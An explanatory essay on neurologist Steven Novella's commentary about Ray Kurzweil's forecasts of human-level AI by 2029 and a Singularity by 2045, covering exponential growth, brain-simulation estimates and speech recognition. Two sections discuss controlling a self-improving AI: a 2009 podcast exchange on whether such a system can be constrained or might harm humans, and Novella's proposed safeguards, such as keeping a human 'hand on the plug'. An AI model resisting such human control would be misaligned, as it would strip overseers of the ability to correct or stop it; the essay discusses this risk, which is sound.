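# Steven Novella on Ray Kurzweil and the technological Singularity

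## Kurzweil's case for human-level AI by 2029 and a Singularity by 2045

Steven Novella is a clinical neurologist at Yale University School of Medicine who hosts *The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe* (SGU), a weekly science podcast, and writes the blog NeuroLogica. *About The Author* (2007) lists neuroscience, critical thinking and the treatment of science in the media among the blog's subjects. Since at least 2008, he has commented on the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that a "Singularity" will follow around 2045. The forecast is relevant to his work as a neurologist because it depends on how soon scientists will understand the brain, and to his work as a skeptic because it is a very large claim with a specific date.

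Kurzweil came to forecasting through invention. In high school he programmed a computer to compose piano music. He then studied at MIT under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and developed a flatbed scanner, a reading machine for the blind and a synthesizer that imitates orchestral instruments, according to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*. In the 1970s he decided that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, not because engineers cannot make them work. He began to chart the price and power of electronics so he could design for the components that would be available a few years later. He developed these charts into a theory of history. He remains a standard name on the subject, and Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) included him among six executives, researchers, futurists and philosophers.

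In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. The word comes from mathematics, where it describes a point near which a value grows without limit, as 1/x does when x approaches zero, and from astrophysics, where it names the centre of a black hole. Others had applied the idea to technology before Kurzweil. John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of an approaching singularity in human history, I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge adopted the term in the 1980s. Kurzweil uses it as a metaphor. He writes in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that growth rates stay finite, but that people with today's intelligence cannot comprehend what comes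 after the Singularity.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil derives his dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies improve exponentially because each advance speeds up the next. Unlike linear growth, which adds a fixed amount in each period, exponential growth multiplies by a fixed factor, so it looks flat for a long time and then climbs steeply.

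The mechanism is a feedback loop in which engineers use the best tools of one generation to make the tools of the next. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil gives the example of computers, which people first designed on paper and assembled by hand, whereas today's designers use computers to work out many details of the next generation. Kurzweil (2001) models the loop in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* using V, the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W, the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V because better computers help engineers learn faster. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, dW/dt = kW, so it grows exponentially.

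Kurzweil adds a second feedback loop. As computing becomes cheaper, it attracts more money, and more people and machines work on improving it, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises and the doubling time shrinks. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

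Moore's law, the best-known part of the curve, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Novella gives the interval as roughly 18 months, and Kurzweil, in the 2001 essay, gives it as 24. Smaller transistors also switch faster, so Kurzweil says computing power quadruples every 24 months, or doubles every year.

Kurzweil does not expect Moore's law to last. He argues that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off near its physical limits. In 2001 he predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest. He argues that computing power will keep growing overall because engineers switch to a new technology as the old one nears its limit. He counts five technologies so far: electromechanical calculators like those used for the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors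 and integrated circuits. He expected the sixth to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes.

Exponential growth in nature usually stops, as Kurzweil acknowledges with the standard example of rabbits that multiply in a new habitat until food and space run out. He replies that technology draws on resources that do not run out in the same way, namely the growing power of its tools and the ingenuity of people in a changing market. Matter and energy ultimately limit computation, but he places that limit beyond this century. His reply rests largely on history. Engineers have kept the curve going through four changes of technology, but nothing in the feedback loop guarantees that the next replacement will be ready when the old technology reaches its limits.

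Computing is the clearest case, but Kurzweil finds similar curves in data storage, communications, DNA sequencing and the resolution of brain scanners. Kurzweil (2006) also counted the understanding of biology as an information technology. Once researchers can record and simulate a subject as data, he expects their progress to match the pace of computing, so he uses the trend in chips to forecast progress in medicine and the understanding of minds.

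Kurzweil also uses the law to explain why experts disagree with him. He says people assume change will continue at its recent rate, which he calls the "intuitive linear" view, and that specialists are prone to this because they are immersed in the difficulties of their current work. His 2024 example is Tomaso Poggio, an MIT expert on AI and cognitive science. In October 2014, Poggio said machines that can describe the content of an image were at least two decades away, but Google showed one the next month.

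In its simplest form, with a constant doubling time, the law is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/T)

where C₀ is the computing power that a fixed sum buys at the start, t the time elapsed and T the doubling time. From 2008 to 2029 is 21 years, or 252 months. With a doubling every 18 months that makes 14 doublings, and 2¹⁴ is 16,384, so a dollar in 2029 would buy 16,384 times as much computing as a dollar in 2008. The result is very sensitive to T:

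| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Doublings, 2008–2029 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Transistor count, Kurzweil in 2001 | 10.5 | about 1,450-fold |
| 18 months | Moore's law as Novella gives it | 14 | 16,384-fold |
| 16 months | Price-performance, Kurzweil in 2024 | 15.75 | about 55,000-fold |
| 12 months | Power of information technology, Kurzweil in 2005 | 21 | about 2.1 million-fold |

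The sixteen-month figure agrees with another number in the 2024 book, where Kurzweil reports that a dollar, after inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when the 2005 book came out. That is about thirteen and a half doublings over some 18 years, or one every sixteen months. This supports the claim of sustained exponential growth, but it is slower than the yearly doubling he described in 2005, so it lends little support to the second loop, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking.

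### Hardware and software

Kurzweil's hardware claim begins with an estimate of the brain's computing capacity. He takes 100 billion neurons, gives each an average of 1,000 connections, and assumes 200 calculations per second in each connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

In 2001 Kurzweil projected that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain around 2023. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) projected that supercomputers would reach that capacity by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2020. The projections assume that simulated neural connections require at most a hundredth as much computing as conventional calculations. Without that assumption, the dates would be about six years later.

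Even a large error in Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power would change his predicted date only slightly. If the true figure is ten times higher, computers need 3.3 more doublings, which take a little over three years at one doubling a year and five years at one every 18 months. This tolerance for error is one of the argument's better features, and it covers most disputes about how many calculations a synapse performs. Kurzweil writes that by 2023 a single virtual machine on Google's cloud could perform about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. That is some 1,300 times his estimate for the brain, though no one could have bought such a machine for $1,000.

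Kurzweil says plainly that matching the brain's capacity does not by itself give a computer human abilities. In the 2001 essay he calls hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He repeats the point in the 2005 book, calling the software of intelligence "even more critical" in a passage that AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes.

In 2001 and 2005, Kurzweil expected the software for human-level AI to come mainly from reverse engineering the brain, which means learning how it works well enough to reproduce it in a computer. Researchers could slice a frozen brain into very thin layers and record every neuron and connection. They could also scan living brains from outside with increasingly fine instruments, or eventually from inside with robots the size of blood cells, which he expected to be practical by 2030. In 2005 he wrote that brain-scanning resolution was doubling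 every year and that scientists already had impressive models of about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. From this he projected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s.

Kurzweil's claim about software is weaker than his claim about hardware. For hardware he has a measured quantity, a target and a rate, but for software he has only the rate at which scanners and databases are improving, and he assumes that understanding will soon follow. AI Impacts, a research group that reconstructed the book's argument, points out that he never measures the growth of software in years or compares it with that of hardware, so a reader cannot tell whether the software would be ready in time.

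By 2024, Kurzweil could give a different account of where the software would come from. In a neural network, simple units pass signals to one another through weighted connections, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs match the examples. Frank Rosenblatt, who built one of the first such networks, told Kurzweil in 1964 that stacking many layers might overcome its limits, but the computers of the time were far too weak to test this. Kurzweil calculates that the computing power a dollar buys grew about 2.8-billion-fold between 1969 and 2016, and networks with many layers began to work. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn to predict text, came out of this line of research. Their designers borrowed only loosely from the brain and built them without a full account of how it works. In this version of the case, cheap hardware not only runs the software but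 also lets engineers train software that nobody could have written by hand.

### Two dates

Kurzweil predicts human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), by 2029. He first published that date in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and tied it to the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. He has a bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules stricter than most versions of the test. He thinks a machine that passes will already surpass the best humans in most fields and will have to hide some of its abilities to seem human.

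Few specialists agreed with Kurzweil's 2029 date when he announced it. Stanford held a conference on the forecast in 2000. LifeArchitect's *Ray Kurzweil* quotes him recalling that about 80 percent of the several hundred experts there expected human-level AI but thought it would take a hundred years. In a 2018 survey, the estimate was still around 2060. By May 2022, the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus had reached 2029.

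In June 2024 Kurzweil confirmed that he still expected AGI by 2029, defining it as AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can. The AI critic Gary Marcus had interpreted an interview with Kurzweil as moving the date to a later year, perhaps 2032, and then published a correction. Marcus (2024) quotes an email of 22 June in which Kurzweil says he has "not revised and not redefined" the prediction. His remark in the interview was about matching the best human poets, which he considers a higher bar that might take longer. Marcus himself predicts that AGI will not arrive by 2029. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* reports that Kurzweil also kept the date in a conversation with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. When told of forecasts for 2026, he answered that much in that year would resemble AGI but that people "really won't be convinced".

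Kurzweil expects the Singularity by 2045, about sixteen years after human-level AI, and describes it as a merger of humans with AI as well as the arrival of superior machines. He argues that once machines match people, they will also have advantages that people lack: they can copy skills from one machine to another in moments, send signals at least three million times faster than nerves do, and redesign themselves. He expects people to connect the outer layers of their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, which would extend human minds "many millions-fold" by 2045.

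AI Impacts reconstructs how Kurzweil arrived at 2045. He projects that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. If the world spends about $10¹² a year on computing, a billion times that amount, it will add 10²⁶ calculations per second annually, roughly the capacity of all living human brains. Kurzweil does not consider that enough for a Singularity. He sets the date in the mid-2040s, when he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and the yearly addition to be a billion times the capacity of humanity. AI Impacts objects that he gives no clear reason why a Singularity should require a billion times human capacity rather than an equal amount.

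The calculation also requires much faster growth than the 2029 forecast. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in twelve to fifteen years takes about thirty doublings, or one every five or six months. If the doubling time stayed at the 2024 book's sixteen months, the gain over the same years would be roughly a thousandfold instead of a billionfold. Kurzweil's 2045 date therefore depends heavily on the second feedback loop, which shortens the doubling time, while his case for 2029 does not require it.

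## Novella's view before 2022: human-level AI is likely, its date uncertain

Novella accepted Kurzweil's reasoning about exponential growth before he wrote about the 2029 forecast. In NeuroLogica Blog's *More on Computers and Consciousness* (2007), he answers a reader who thought machine minds would take ten or a hundred times longer than the predicted 40 to 50 years. Novella agrees that prediction is risky, but he sides with Kurzweil against the "intuitive linear" view. If information technology keeps growing exponentially, he writes, a compact machine will exceed the brain's processing power and memory in 40 to 50 years, or between 2047 and 2057. He expects any error to be 10 to 20 years, not centuries.

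These dates are much later than Kurzweil's estimate that personal computers would match the brain by about 2020. The difference may come from Novella's cautious assumption that a digital machine might need a million times the brain's processing power to imitate its analog workings. A factor of a million is about twenty doublings, or thirty years at one doubling every 18 months. Novella is less sure that engineers can replicate the brain's complexity, or scan a brain well enough to copy it, but he thinks both are feasible on roughly the same time scale.

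Kurzweil warns that people who expect linear progress underestimate the future, whereas Novella says they overestimate progress in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. Both can be right, depending on how steep a line people imagine. A line that continues today's rate of growth lies below the exponential curve from the start, but a steeper line stays above the curve until the curve overtakes it. Novella's version allows for a couple of disappointing decades, which could include Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, only 22 years away in 2007.

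### Doubling Kurzweil's 21 years

Novella took up the 2029 forecast in February 2008. A US National Academy of Engineering panel that included Kurzweil had just named reverse engineering the brain as one of the great challenges of the century. In NeuroLogica Blog's *Reverse Engineering the Brain* (2008), Novella calls success by 2100 highly likely. Neuroscientists already knew in detail how neurons conduct signals and affect one another, though each closer look revealed more complexity. They knew far less about how the brain represents information, such as the number 3 or the word "pterodactyl". Novella compares neuroscientists to astronomers who have only recently turned their telescopes to the sky.

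He considers the hardware part of Kurzweil's forecast "highly probable", because Moore's law had held for decades and engineers had so far found a way around every obstacle. He is less confident about the software part, because conceptual problems could stall progress for an unknown length of time. He still gives it "a high probability", without putting a number on it, and says he can think of no theoretical reason why AI should be impossible.

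Novella's evidence for the software came from the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio, who was optimistic in 2008, though Kurzweil later used him as an example of an expert too pessimistic about machine vision. Poggio had built a computer model of the human visual system to study the brain, and found that it recognized images better than earlier AI systems of its kind. Novella concludes that understanding the brain and building AI are becoming a single research program, in which a good enough model of a brain would also work as an artificial brain. Kurzweil proposes a similar route to the software. The evidence is limited to one success, in vision, and Novella does not argue that abstract thought will be as easy to model.

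In the post's best-known calculation, Novella allows for error by doubling the 21 years left until Kurzweil's date, which still brings human-level AI by 2050. He uses this to show that even a large mistake would leave the goal within the century. But the calculation doesn't make 2050 the latest possible date. Doubling the wait makes sense when a forecaster has the rate of progress wrong, but Novella worries about a missing idea, and the time needed to find one doesn't depend on Kurzweil's 21 years.

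Eight months later, Novella discussed the Turing test, to which Kurzweil had tied his 2029 date. NeuroLogica Blog's *An Upcoming Turing Test* (2008) previews a Loebner Prize contest in which six programs would take the test. Novella found it easy to tell such programs' conversation from a person's. But he could imagine AI passing the test in the "not-too-distant future", once programmers had written more complex algorithms and added some human quirks. He thought the test would then become obsolete, because judges see only a machine's answers and cannot distinguish real thought from a clever simulation.

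Novella thought a conscious machine would need to do more than answer questions well. It would have to monitor its own internal state and keep thinking when nobody was questioning it. He would look for these features inside the machine, and he expected neuroscience to explain what to look for. In March 2007 he wrote on NeuroLogica Blog that science gives no reason to rule out machine consciousness. But his standard complicates any comparison of dates. If a program won Kurzweil's bet in 2029, it would fulfil Kurzweil's prediction, but Novella could accept the result and still deny that the machine had a mind.

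### "Essentially correct", but perhaps decades early

In February 2009 Kurzweil announced Singularity University, a school for nanotechnology, biotechnology and AI backed by Google and NASA. Novella welcomed it in NeuroLogica Blog's *Singularity University* (2009), arguing that science needs bold speculation as well as strict testing. He says funders should spend most of their money on research likely to succeed and progressively smaller shares on more speculative work. Kurzweil's ideas belong in the speculative part, but Novella calls him "essentially correct" that computers will eventually out-think humans. He is less confident about the timing and says Kurzweil may be off by "a few decades" at most.

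The post gives 2050 as Kurzweil's date for computers to surpass humans. Kurzweil's own dates are 2029 and 2045; Novella had reached 2050 in 2008 by doubling the wait. The difference affects how much Novella was conceding, because a few decades after 2050 means the 2070s or 2080s, while a few decades after 2029 means the 2050s. The later dates fit his 2007 estimate, which extends to 2077 with the full 20-year error added.

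Novella added a note to the post about two brain simulations that readers had raised in the comments. Blue Brain, led by Henry Markram, had simulated a column of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons and 30 million connections, and its scientists hoped to start on an entire brain within a few years. In the other project, researchers at IBM and the University of Nevada had used a supercomputer with 4,096 processors to simulate 8 million neurons at a tenth of natural speed. According to Novella's source, a whole mouse brain has about twice as many neurons. Novella thought that simulating a whole brain within a few years was "overly optimistic", based on computing power alone. He also expected that the first simulated brain would not be precisely human, because scientists did not know the brain's connections well enough.

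Rough arithmetic supports him on the computing power. With Kurzweil's figure of 100 billion neurons, a human brain is 12,500 times the size of the mouse simulation, and simulating it at full speed takes another ten times the computing power. That is about 17 doublings, or 25 years at one every 18 months, which gives a date in the early 2030s. Scaling up from Blue Brain's column takes 23 doublings, which gives the early 2040s. A simulation of that size would therefore take more than a few years, but the dates are not far from Kurzweil's. The arithmetic covers only the size of the simulation. A machine with the right number of neurons would not be a working model of a brain if it were wired without knowledge of the real connections.

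### Tesla, supplements and the podcast

The SGU hosts discussed the new school the next day, in *SGU Episode 185* (2009). Bob Novella, who presented the item, was the most enthusiastic. He wondered why he wanted so badly to attend a nine-week course that cost $25,000, and said he could see technologies coming that most people didn't know about. He called Kurzweil an amazing inventor and thought people found him controversial mainly because he expected change to come so fast.

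Steven Novella disagreed about the source of the controversy. He placed Kurzweil's forecasts at "the optimistic end of the spectrum" but objected far more to his health regimen. Kurzweil was taking about 230 supplements in the hope of living until technology could make him immortal. Steven called this "pure pseudoscience" and said that no evidence supported it and that it was probably doing Kurzweil more harm than good. He added that Kurzweil and a partner were selling the regimen. He compared Kurzweil to Nikola Tesla, the brilliant and eccentric inventor, and described him as a provocative thinker who was also "a total charlatan".

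That last word is harsher than anything in the blog post and does not fit the rest of Steven's description. A charlatan knows that what he sells is worthless, but Kurzweil takes the supplements himself, so he presumably believes in them. Later in the segment, Steven settled on "a bit kooky" and said he wanted to understand how one person could be so credulous about supplements and so interesting about AI. He also mentioned Linus Pauling, a great scientist who ended his career promoting what Steven called quackery.

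The other hosts differed over how much the supplements mattered. Jay Novella regarded Kurzweil as a visionary and the regimen as wishful thinking rather than madness. Rebecca Watson replied that the regimen could be harmful because Kurzweil's name gave it credibility, but she argued that skeptics should judge ideas separately from the people who hold them. Bob admitted he had not looked into the supplements, perhaps on purpose, and found them disappointing.

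Watson's principle is the right one for the forecast, because a bad belief about vitamins does not make a curve of computing power wrong. Steven applied much the same principle on the blog, where he held medicine to a more conservative standard than other sciences because its mistakes directly harm patients. But he noticed a possible source of bias in Kurzweil, who seemed "highly invested" in living to see the future he predicted, which would give him a reason to prefer early dates. This justifies checking his dates more carefully, but it does not show that they are wrong.

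### Whether anyone could constrain a self-improving AI

By September 2009 the podcast had moved on to what might happen after machines reached human-level intelligence. In *SGU Episode 218* (2009), Steven Novella introduced Michael Vassar, president of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was about to hold a conference where Kurzweil would speak. A questioner later asked Vassar how people could constrain a self-improving AI so that it does not decide humanity is irrelevant. A partial transcript identifies the questioner only as "SGU", who may have been Novella or another host.

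Vassar rejected the idea of constraining an AI altogether. He considered it suicidal to build a machine with hostile aims and then try to hold it back, and he thought constraints were unnecessary if its makers gave it the right preferences from the start. The questioner was worried instead that a machine might begin as harmless and become dangerous as it rewrote itself. Vassar answered that the machine would not see a change of goals as an improvement. In his example, an AI that wants ice cream will look for better ways to get ice cream, however intelligent it becomes, and will not decide to want chocolate instead. He limited this claim to a single AI that has no randomness in its design and did not start from a human mind.

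The questioner then objected that an AI that never stopped wanting ice cream might conclude that human brains were the best ingredient. Vassar agreed that stable goals protect people only if the goals are right, so he wanted an AI that would pursue whatever humans value. He admitted that people find it hard to describe what they value, and thought a machine would probably have to learn it by studying human brains. His reply replaced the problem of controlling a machine with the problem of specifying its goals, and he did not offer a method for doing so.

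### Danger without a date

Novella became less willing to name dates. In his August 2010 NeuroLogica Blog post *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, he wrote that scientists would eventually build an artificial brain, but that he "would not hazard a guess as to when".

There is little record of Novella's views on timing from 2011 to 2021. NeuroLogica Blog's *A New Turing Test?* (2011) discusses a proposal by the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi to ask a machine what is wrong with a picture, such as one of a person floating in mid-air. They argued that nobody could program a computer for every such oddity, so success would require real understanding. Novella doubted this. IBM's Watson had recently beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with what he regarded as brute force, and he expected growing computer power to make all tests of this type obsolete, though he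 did not say when.

In June 2014 the organizers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by convincing 33 percent of 30 judges that it was human. The same program had been a finalist in the contest Novella previewed in 2008. His NeuroLogica Blog post *Turing Test 2014* (2014) calls the result an incremental advance at best. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could excuse its ignorance and odd English. Novella thought there was no intelligence behind its answers, so its success gave him no reason to expect human-level AI any sooner.

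That December, after warnings about AI from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, Novella came closest to giving a date. In NeuroLogica Blog's *The Future Threat of AI* (2014), he supposes that a computer might think as well as a human in 50 years, and that in 100 years one might think a million times faster, with unpredictable motives. He offers the first date, 2064, as an illustration rather than a forecast. A millionfold gain over the second 50 years would require speed to double about every two and a half years, which is slower than Moore's law. Novella thought even this slower version of Kurzweil's future justified concern, because he saw no reason for machines to stop improving once they had matched people.

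Novella did not think anyone could yet say what would follow. Machines might compete with humanity, or people might merge with them. He gave more attention than Hawking had in his warning to a gentler danger, in which AI systems manage society so well that people no longer understand their own institutions and lose their freedom to overprotective caretakers. He used "true AI" to mean a fully self-aware machine, which is a stricter standard than human performance on every cognitive task. But much of what he feared does not depend on self-awareness, since a system could run institutions that nobody understands without being conscious.

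As precautions, Novella proposed that developers build in safeguards and avoid creating autonomous robots that can copy themselves, that governments not put AI in command of weapons, and that a human always have a "hand on the plug". He feared that countries would abandon such limits if they expected their rivals to do so, so he favored enforceable international agreements. Vassar had dismissed this kind of external constraint five years earlier. Such constraints make sense for the machines that come before human-level AI, but Novella did not explain how a person could keep control of the plug against a machine that thinks a million times faster.

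Five years later, he still expected human-level AI. NeuroLogica Blog's *AI and Scaffolding Networks* (2019) reviews a commentary by Anthony Zador, who argued that animals learn quickly because their genes give them brains already structured for certain kinds of learning, and that AI designers should imitate this. Novella thought the exchange of ideas between neuroscience and AI would eventually lead to an artificial human brain, or at least to human-level general AI. He gave no year, but remarked that AI developers had learned long ago that a general AI, able to master tasks through abstract understanding, was "decades away at least". He also thought ethical objections to creating a virtual human brain might lead developers to keep building task-specific AI instead.

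## Where they disagree: exponential progress and the complexity of the brain

Novella's most detailed criticism of Kurzweil is a NeuroLogica Blog post of 23 August 2010 about Kurzweil's quarrel with the biologist PZ Myers over reverse engineering the brain. At the time, Kurzweil expected reverse engineering to supply most of the software for human-level AI. Novella disputes Kurzweil's claims that exponential progress makes the date predictable and that the brain is simpler than it looks.

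The quarrel began with a press report of a talk Kurzweil gave that month at the Singularity Summit. Ganapati wrote in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020* that reverse-engineering the brain might be only a decade away. The article also reported Kurzweil as saying that "the design of the brain is in the genome" and that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate it. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers took this as a plan to derive the brain from its genes and compared Kurzweil to the New Age author Deepak Chopra.

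Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades, not one, and that he had mentioned the genome only to estimate how complex the brain's design is. Novella accepts both corrections. The later date matches Kurzweil's earlier forecasts, and Kurzweil and Myers agree that reverse engineering the brain requires studying the brain itself. The SGU hosts covered the dispute in *SGU Episode 266* (2010) and *SGU Episode 267* (2010). Novella recalls in his post that on the show he discussed how brain functions develop, whereas Myers had focused on proteins.

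### Problems that get harder as tools improve

Novella still accepts that some technologies improve exponentially, and he considers the Human Genome Project an excellent example. It started slowly and many people thought it was behind schedule, but it finished years early. He explains that the last tenth of the genome was about as hard to decode as the first, so faster machines led directly to faster progress. If the amount decoded doubles every year, a project that is 1 percent complete is less than seven years from the end, because seven doublings multiply the total by 128.

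But Novella thinks Kurzweil picks cases that suit his argument. In some fields, each gain is harder than the one before. He illustrates this with what he calls "symbolic figures", in which each 1 percent improvement is ten times harder than the last. He believes understanding the brain is a problem of this kind, because neuroscientists find more complexity as they learn more.

His illustration can be worked through. Suppose that computing capacity doubles every 18 months and that researchers get through work in proportion to it. Capacity then grows tenfold in about 3.3 doublings, or five years. Each new step requires ten times the work of the last, but researchers have ten times the capacity by then, so every step takes about five years. Progress is steady instead of explosive, but it does not stop. In general, if each step is k times as hard as the one before and capacity doubles every T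 years, a step takes T × log₂ k years:

| Difficulty of each 1% step compared with the last | Time per step | Time from 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | about 2.5 months | about 2 years |
| 2 times | 18 months | 13.5 years |
| 10 times | about 5 years | about 45 years |

The outcome depends on k, which nobody has measured for brain research. If difficulty grows more slowly than exponentially, progress still accelerates, and Kurzweil's second feedback loop would also speed up progress by shortening T. Novella therefore identifies a way Kurzweil's forecast could fail, but doesn't show that it will.

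The genome project is a less tidy example than either man suggests. When SkepticBlog republished the NeuroLogica Blog post, a reader commented that large regions near the centres and ends of chromosomes were still too hard to sequence. Researchers needed new methods to read the last 8 percent or so, and did not publish a complete human genome until 2022, about two decades after the project officially ended. The work was roughly equal for most of the genome but much harder for the final part, which supports Novella's general point but weakens his example.

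Myers makes a related criticism in his second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. He asks why Kurzweil chose his date instead of one 5 or 50 years away. He says Kurzweil has no measure of how much scientists know about the brain, how much they need to know or how quickly they are learning it. He adds that a penny in the bank today will not be worth a million dollars in 20 years, although it grows exponentially. It would have to double every nine months to reach that amount, and at 3 percent interest it would be worth less than two cents.

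The rate is the most important of the three missing numbers. If knowledge of the brain doubled every year, a scientist who thought the field was 1 percent complete when it was really 0.001 percent complete would be wrong by only ten years. Kurzweil's method can therefore work with a very poor estimate of the starting point, but it needs a known doubling time for understanding, which he does not have. Novella agrees with Myers that Kurzweil has not quantified what scientists know, and adds that scientists don't know how much they are missing.

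Novella also objects that Kurzweil's forecast, that scientists will understand the brain's "basic functions", is vague enough for Kurzweil to claim it has come true at any time. Novella says one could argue that scientists already understood these functions in 2010.

### Speech recognition since 2010

Novella's main example of diminishing returns is speech recognition, a field Kurzweil had worked in. The technology was usable in 2010, but Novella says improvements in accuracy had slowed and people had adopted it far less than Kurzweil predicted.

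Kurzweil's own review of his predictions supports the point about adoption. In the 1990s he predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictation, using software far more accurate than human transcribers. In The Kurzweil Library's *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he grades this "partially correct" because dictation apps had just become popular on phones, but concedes that most text was not produced this way. The review covers 147 predictions for 2009, not just his favourite cases, and he counts 115 as entirely correct, though the grades are his own.

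Novella's view of accuracy was common at the time. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn’t Dead* discusses an essay by Robert Fortner, who argued that accuracy stopped improving in 2001, before it reached human levels. According to Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, accuracy had peaked at 80 percent, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found no change in 2006. Adding data or computing power had made no difference. Novella's illustration is less pessimistic, because in it more computing always brings further progress.

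Progress in speech recognition resumed when engineers adopted neural networks with many layers. Accuracy is usually measured by the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript made by people. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of a Microsoft system on recorded phone calls. The system's error rate was 5.8 percent on conversations between strangers and 11.0 percent on calls between friends and relatives, compared with 5.9 and 11.3 percent for professional transcribers.

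A team at IBM doubted the figures for human transcribers and had people transcribe the calls again. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), the team concluded that machines had not yet matched people on the calls between strangers, and that parity was "a distant dream" for the calls between friends and relatives. Even by Microsoft's figures, machines did not match human transcribers until seven years after Kurzweil had expected them to be far ahead.

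Error rates have since fallen further. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 systems, and by March 2026 the lowest word error rates were an average of 5.42 percent on short English clips and 7.32 percent on long recordings. Later in 2026, *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) reported error rates of about 4.4 percent for the leaders on the same site, compared with 20 to 30 percent for the best systems of 2005. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, which uses different recordings, listed a lowest error rate of 1.7 percent in November 2026 and several others near 2 percent.

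Some speech is harder to transcribe than these averages suggest. Harrington and colleagues used CrisperWhisper, an open-source system, to transcribe existing quiet-room recordings of thirteen young men with Bradford and Leicester accents. Errors made up about 10 percent of the transcripts, and most of the substituted words changed the meaning. CrisperWhisper is not among the best systems, but it did markedly worse with these speakers than on the public leaderboard, where its average error rate was 6.67 percent. The real gap is probably larger, because Harrington and colleagues counted a misheard phrase as one error, while the standard measure may count several.

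Accuracy rose from 80 percent in 2010 to about 95.6 percent in 2026, or roughly one percentage point a year. The comparison is rough because the tests differ, but under Novella's symbolic figures the same gain would have taken 78 years. With computing power doubling every 18 months, one point a year implies that each point was about 1.6 times as hard as the last, rather than ten times as in Novella's figures. He never offered the tenfold figure as a measurement, and the returns did diminish compared with the growth in computing. Errors halved about every seven years, while computing power grew roughly thirtyfold in that time.

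Speech recognition is therefore still a good example of slow progress, but no longer of a stalled technology. Its history fits Novella's warning that nobody can predict the obstacles and breakthroughs in a single field. It also fits Kurzweil's argument that a new method takes over when an old one reaches its limit. In this case, cheap computing made the new method practical. But an observer in 2010 could not have used a chart of computing power to predict when speech recognition would recover, and Kurzweil needs to make that kind of prediction about the brain.

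### How much a small genome can show

Kurzweil bases his argument about the brain's complexity on the human genome, which has three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and takes two bits to record, so the genome contains six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes by his rounding. Much of it is repetitive, and he estimates that it could be compressed to 50 million bytes without loss. He assigns half of that to the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code. Ganapati reports that Terry Sejnowski, who led a computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed that a million lines might be enough.

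Myers answered that the genome holds molecular tools and rules for using them, not the brain's design. The brain takes shape as cells interact with one another and with their surroundings. His first example is RHEB, a small protein that would take up about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's scheme. Biologists learned what it does by experimenting on how it affects other proteins, and could not have worked this out from its sequence. Myers predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to describe all of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence. He was right, although in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved a narrower problem he had mentioned, predicting a protein's shape from its sequence.

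This example weakens Kurzweil's case less than Myers supposed. Myers wrote that nobody could simulate a brain without knowing exactly how RHEB works, but a model need not include every detail of the original. A program that emulates a computer chip reproduces its logic without simulating its electrons. Kurzweil told the conference that he wanted to understand the brain's principles of operation, not necessarily to build "a grand simulation". It is not known whether those principles can be separated from the chemistry, and the size of the genome is not enough to tell.

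In his defence, Kurzweil said that he was answering theorists who thought a comparable system would require trillions of lines of code. He argued that the genome limits how much information the brain can contain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment". Novella replied that no such brain exists, because a brain develops through interaction from the start. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation, binocular vision needs two working eyes, the motor system needs to work against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to language.

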